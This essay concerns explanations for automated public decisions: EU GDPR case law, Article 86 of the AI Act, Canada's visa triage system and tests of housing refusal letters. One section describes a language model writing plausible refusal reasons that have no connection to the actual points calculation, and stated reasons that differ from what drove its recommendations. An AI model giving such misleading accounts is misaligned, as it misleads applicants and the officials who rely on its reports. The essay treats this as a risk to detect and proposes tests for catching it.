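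When an agency buys software, the supplier may treat its method as a trade secret. The court ruled that the organisation must then show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the supplier's interests against those of the person affected. A country cannot create a blanket exemption for trade secrets.

An agency also can't safely avoid these duties by having a clerk pass on the computer's result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox. That case was about contracts, so it is less certain how the ruling applies to a housing authority that relies on a supplier's risk score.

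### A right with an awkward start date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further by also covering decisions in which an official has the final say. The current text is in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. People can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many of those that agencies use for benefits, school admissions, policing and visas. The article excludes safety components in services such as electricity and water, so a household that loses power in a rotating outage may have no claim to an explanation.

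The housing applicant may not have one either. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce its output, so a points rule that councillors wrote and a clerk could apply by hand probably does not count. If it doesn't, she would have to rely on the GDPR and her own country's administrative law.

Opinions differ on how much Article 86 adds. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, plays down its practical importance, partly because the court has interpreted the GDPR broadly. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Both could be right, since much depends on whether agencies answer requests with the facts of the case or with a paragraph about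 the software.

It is unclear when the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act begins. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer guide from Austria's Sozialministerium, gives the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed the requirements for this kind of high-risk system to 2 December 2027, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. But the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026.

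An agency could object that the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part, so the right covers no systems until December 2027. If its system is already in service by then, the agency might have longer, because public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring existing systems into line with the Act unless the design changes significantly. For some years, then, the GDPR will often be the safer basis for a request.

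Canada regulates automated decision systems more than the letters that tell applicants the outcome. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire the federal government uses to score the risks of an automated system before it goes into use. The score places the system on one of four levels, with more safeguards required at higher levels. Officials can meet all the requirements and still send an applicant a letter that doesn't explain the decision.

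There is a good reason not to make these duties depend on public approval. The Austrian customer could not dispute a credit rating without knowing its basis, and would still need that information even if every survey found that it annoyed people. If a truthful reason lowers approval of an agency because the rule is bad, as in Rotterdam's selection of people for fraud investigations, the agency did not deserve the approval it lost. If approval falls because the letter is badly written, the agency can rewrite it.

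### Somewhere to take the complaint

What an applicant needs from a decision letter depends on what has gone wrong. If a housing applicant reads that she has waited four years and knows it is seven, she needs someone who can change the figure. South Africa's social security agency gave people a reason and an appeal but barred them from submitting new evidence, so most could do little with either.

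| What has gone wrong | What she needs to know | Who could put it right |
|---|---|---|
| The authority has recorded four years instead of seven | The figure on file and where it came from | A clerk with access to the register |
| The medical adviser rated a severe illness as moderate | What evidence the adviser saw and what counts as severe | A different adviser |
| The rule gives no points for a damp home | That the damp is on file and earned nothing | Councillors, or a court |
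| Someone else's score is too high | That independent staff check the winners' files | An auditor |

Many agencies' only remedy is to have a person review the case. A clerk can correct an applicant's recorded waiting time but cannot change how many points the rules give for damp. An applicant who appeals about those points will lose, even if everyone at the authority agrees with her. An honest letter would tell her that the appeal panel cannot change the rule and when councillors will next review it.

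People also value a different safeguard, human involvement before the decision. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked 1,598 American online workers to judge procedures for searching people in areas where violence was likely, admitting pupils who were likely to graduate, and sending refugees where they were likely to find work. Each participant read about the same division of labour between humans and algorithms in all three settings, without learning the result of any case. They rated the procedures' fairness and expected accuracy from 1 to 7.

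| Who decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An official, without a computer | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| An official who always makes a separate analysis as well as consulting the computer | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| An official who usually relies on the computer alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| The computer, and nobody can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The differences are modest. The best and worst procedures are 0.56 points apart, a little over a third of a standard deviation, and participants rated all four above the midpoint. Expected accuracy accounted for much of the advantage of combining a diligent official with a computer, but not for the dislike of leaving everything to the computer, so some of that dislike must have another source.

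Participants rated an official who usually just follows the computer about as fair as an official working alone, and 0.20 points fairer than the computer alone. An agency could therefore look fairer by adding someone who approves most of the computer's decisions, whether or not that person ever catches a mistake. None of the procedures included an appeal. The housing applicant knows something that isn't in the file, so an official who checks the file before the decision would miss it.

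In an experiment in India, Pallavi Prabhakar told a randomly chosen group of citizens that their district had fallen in the government's public ranking on development indicators, and which channels they could use to complain. *What does it take for welfare programmes to work?* (2026), a summary of Prabhakar's doctoral thesis by the Norwegian business school NHH, calls the ranking the country's largest transparency programme. Few citizens knew of it, and 75 percent thought their district was doing better, compared with others, than it was.

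Those who had overestimated their district corrected their beliefs and went to workshops on making complaints. But people did not come to believe that they had more influence over the government. A survey of attitudes alone would have missed the change in behavior.

The experiment is only a partial guide for the housing authority. A district's rank is not a decision about a person, and the summary gives no effect sizes. Prabhakar also gave people the rank and the complaint channels together, so the result cannot show whether a bad rank would have prompted people to act if they had no way to complain. People who attend a workshop may also still not get their road repaired.

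### How Canada explained its visa system, and to whom

Das and colleagues compared what the Canadian government published about one of its systems with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The immigration department uses the system to sort applications for temporary visas, such as those for tourists and visiting relatives, into tiers by complexity. The system automatically approves the eligibility of some simple applications. An officer still screens those applicants for other grounds of refusal, and only officers can refuse anyone.

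By the usual standards, the department disclosed a lot. It published a peer review by the National Research Council, a government research body, and its own impact assessment, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Readers can learn that the model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, and that the reviewers endorsed retraining it every three months. The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept decision trees because they are easier to explain.

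The assessment, however, gives little detail on which facts about an applicant the system uses or how it defines complexity. Only nine of the 65 risk questions allow a written answer rather than a choice from fixed options. The department reported tests for bias and logs of officers' overrides but noted that many of these materials are not public. It rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

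One Reddit user's friend applied for a transit visa for a stop of about four hours, reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay, and was refused on the ground that the friend's finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". The user asked, "Is this not enough?" Others advised one another to prove that they owned property, get a letter from their employer and avoid any hint that they might want to settle in Canada. An Afghan living in Kuwait asked how large a bank balance to show and whether to apply alone or with the family.

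An officer, not the sorting system, refused the person with the four-hour stop, so even a perfect explanation of the system would not have helped. The applicant needed to know how much money would have been enough, or what else had made the officer doubt the trip. The refusal looks like an individual reason because it mentions the applicant's finances, but it gives no figure to check or aim for. Immigration lawyers had earlier complained about generic refusals in connection with Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool that condenses files for officers. In such cases the agency needs to explain what its officers do as much as what its algorithm does.

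The system may affect people mainly through how long they wait, and they get no letter explaining that. Users reported that the official estimate of processing time had risen from about 210 days to over 390, and one had received a decision after 270. Another, who was pregnant, was unsure whether to apply again so that her parents could be there for the birth. If the computer sends simple applications down a faster route, the other applicants may never learn that they are on the slower one. Officers could not tell them, because the department withholds the sorting rules and results from officers to avoid swaying their judgement. That is a sensible precaution against bias, but it means the officer who signs the decision cannot explain part of it.

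The posts do not measure perceived legitimacy. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five forums, but only about 160 (5 percent) were in the groups specifically about these visas. Reddit users are not typical visa applicants, and people who had given up would not be asking for advice. Still, users often wanted to understand a refusal rather than dispute the government's right to make it, so a better letter might help.

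Working out the criteria together also has drawbacks. Das and colleagues point out that a forum helps people with unusual cases less than those with ordinary ones, who can find someone there with the same experience. They also warn that guessing at the criteria can encourage applicants to misrepresent themselves, which gives officers more to check and may delay later applicants.

### When a language model writes the reason

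An authority with 1,800 refusal letters to send will be tempted to have a language model write them. The letters may be clearer than any it has sent before, but their accuracy depends on the information the authority gives the model.

Suppose a clerk gives the model the applicant's file, tells it she was refused, and asks for a considerate explanation. The model might write, "We looked closely at your present home and found that it meets your family's basic needs." That sounds like a reason specific to her, and many refused applicants would find it sensible. But the points rule doesn't count the condition of her home. The model has given a plausible reason for refusing someone like her, with no connection to the calculation that gave her 62 points. She might spend weeks photographing damp, which earns no points, and never notice the three missing years.

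The authority can avoid this by giving the model the record of the decision instead, which lists the four facts, the points for each, the total and the cut-off. The model then only has to put these into plain words, and a simple program can check that every number in the letter matches the record. The model could also write in the language each applicant reads best, or answer a question such as "What if I had waited seven years?" by running the real points formula and reporting the result, 71.

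The problem is harder if the model recommends whom to refuse, because the explanation it gives when asked may not match what led to the recommendation. One way to check is to change a single fact and run the case again. For example, an agency could rerun 1,000 old applications with only the applicants' names changed. If 30 recommendations changed and none of the stated reasons mentioned the name, the reasons had left out something that mattered in those 30 cases. The test can find only influences that somebody thinks to vary, so passing it would not prove that the reasons were complete.

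Officials can also give reasons that differ from their actual ones, and New Zealand caseworkers recorded that food was "not an essential need" without a computer's involvement. But a language model can write a different, well-phrased justification for every refusal in an afternoon, leaving no repeated stock phrase to alert a manager or a journalist. The EU court's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" is a useful standard here because it rules out plausible reasons that played no part in the decision, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

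This is also why acceptance is a poor target. If the authority tried many versions of the letter and kept the one refused applicants rated highest, it might end up with a warm, confident letter that is hard to argue with. The authority's ratings would rise, but more people might also accept a mistake, as in the British credit card experiment.

### Publishing the weights

There is a strong case for publishing everything about the points rule. Applicants can work out their own scores before they apply, and a local newspaper can ask how the 10 points for living in the town affect people who work there but cannot afford the rent. Individual letters are also easier to trust, because neighbours can compare theirs and see that the same rule produced both.

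The case against publishing how a system decides is stronger for predictive systems, because people can hide the facts used to make the prediction, such as a motorbike counted in the Indonesian formula. The list of weights may also be long, unreadable and soon out of date. If the Canadian department published its decision tree and then retrained it every three months, as the reviewers endorsed, an applicant who prepared in January might face different criteria in April.

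Secrecy does not prevent gaming, though. The Reddit users were already adjusting their applications to criteria they had to guess, and an applicant with a good lawyer presumably guesses better. Secrecy may therefore have less effect on how much gaming occurs than on who does it well, which is an argument for at least telling everyone what kinds of evidence count.

The EU court's treatment of trade secrets suggests a middle way between publishing a model's weights and showing them to nobody. An independent body could see the whole system and decide how much the affected person should learn. It could also run the model on thousands of cases and publish how often it selects people from different groups. Outsiders needed this information to find the pattern in Rotterdam, and it reveals little about how to get a better score. The affected person would still need a letter with the facts of the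 case, as the Canadian example shows, because reviewers can have full access to a system that remains closed to the people it sorts.

### Trying the letter on people who were refused

If the housing authority wants to improve its refusal letters, it should start with the record of what decided each case. If it cannot produce one, no wording will help, and it should reconsider the system. Otherwise, it can draft a letter and ask a dozen people refused last year to explain it in their own words. If they think that 70 was the maximum score rather than the cut-off, it should revise the letter.

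The authority then has two candidate letters. Both give the itemised points, the cut-off and the appeal deadline, because people are owed those reasons and it would be unacceptable to withhold them to create a comparison group. The reassuring letter adds a paragraph about how the system puts the neediest households first. The checkable letter instead lists every fact on file with its source, marks those that earned no points and encloses a correction form. The authority sends each version to 900 of its 1,800 refused applicants, chosen at random, and asks them a month later how fair they think the decision was.

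It also needs to know how many mistakes there were to find. Staff who had no part in the original decisions recheck 400 randomly chosen refused files, phoning applicants where necessary, and find that errors lowered the score in 20 of them. That 5 percent rate implies about 45 such errors in each group, although with a sample this size the true number could be from about 26 to 64. The results might look like these invented figures.

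| | Reassuring letter | Checkable letter |
|---|---|---|
| Average fairness rating (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Appeals and correction requests | 40 | 60 |
| Requests that succeeded | 14 | 27 |
| Share of requests that succeeded | 35% | 45% |
| Share of the estimated 45 errors put right | 31% | 60% |

The checkable letter led to 13 more corrections of mistakes than the reassuring letter. An authority that looked only at ratings, or counted complaints as failures, would choose the reassuring letter instead. Chance alone would produce a difference in corrections that large only about one time in 25, so the authority has fair grounds for preferring the checkable letter, though it would do well to repeat the test next year. The ratings are less dependable than the counts of corrections, because perhaps only 30 percent of people will answer the survey, while the authority's own records cover everyone.

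A correction matters most if it can still change the outcome. Most of the 27 people will remain below the cut-off, but two or three may now score above 70, and by then the authority will have let all 200 homes. For a successful appeal to help them, the authority has to hold a few homes back until the appeal deadline or put these people at the top of next year's list.

Letters to refused applicants won't reveal mistakes in an applicant's favour. A household that got a home because a clerk typed 30 points instead of 20 has no reason to write in, so the authority's staff should also recheck some successful files. They should phone some of the people who never replied, too, to find out whether they had checked their points or given up.

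The authority should also track the share of requests that succeed. If the checkable letter had brought in 300 requests and the same 27 had succeeded, clerks would have had to read about eleven requests to find each real mistake, and people with real mistakes would have waited longer for an answer. The authority could then check what the other 273 were about. If most were complaints about the rule, such as the missing points for damp, it should pass them to the councillors who wrote the rule.
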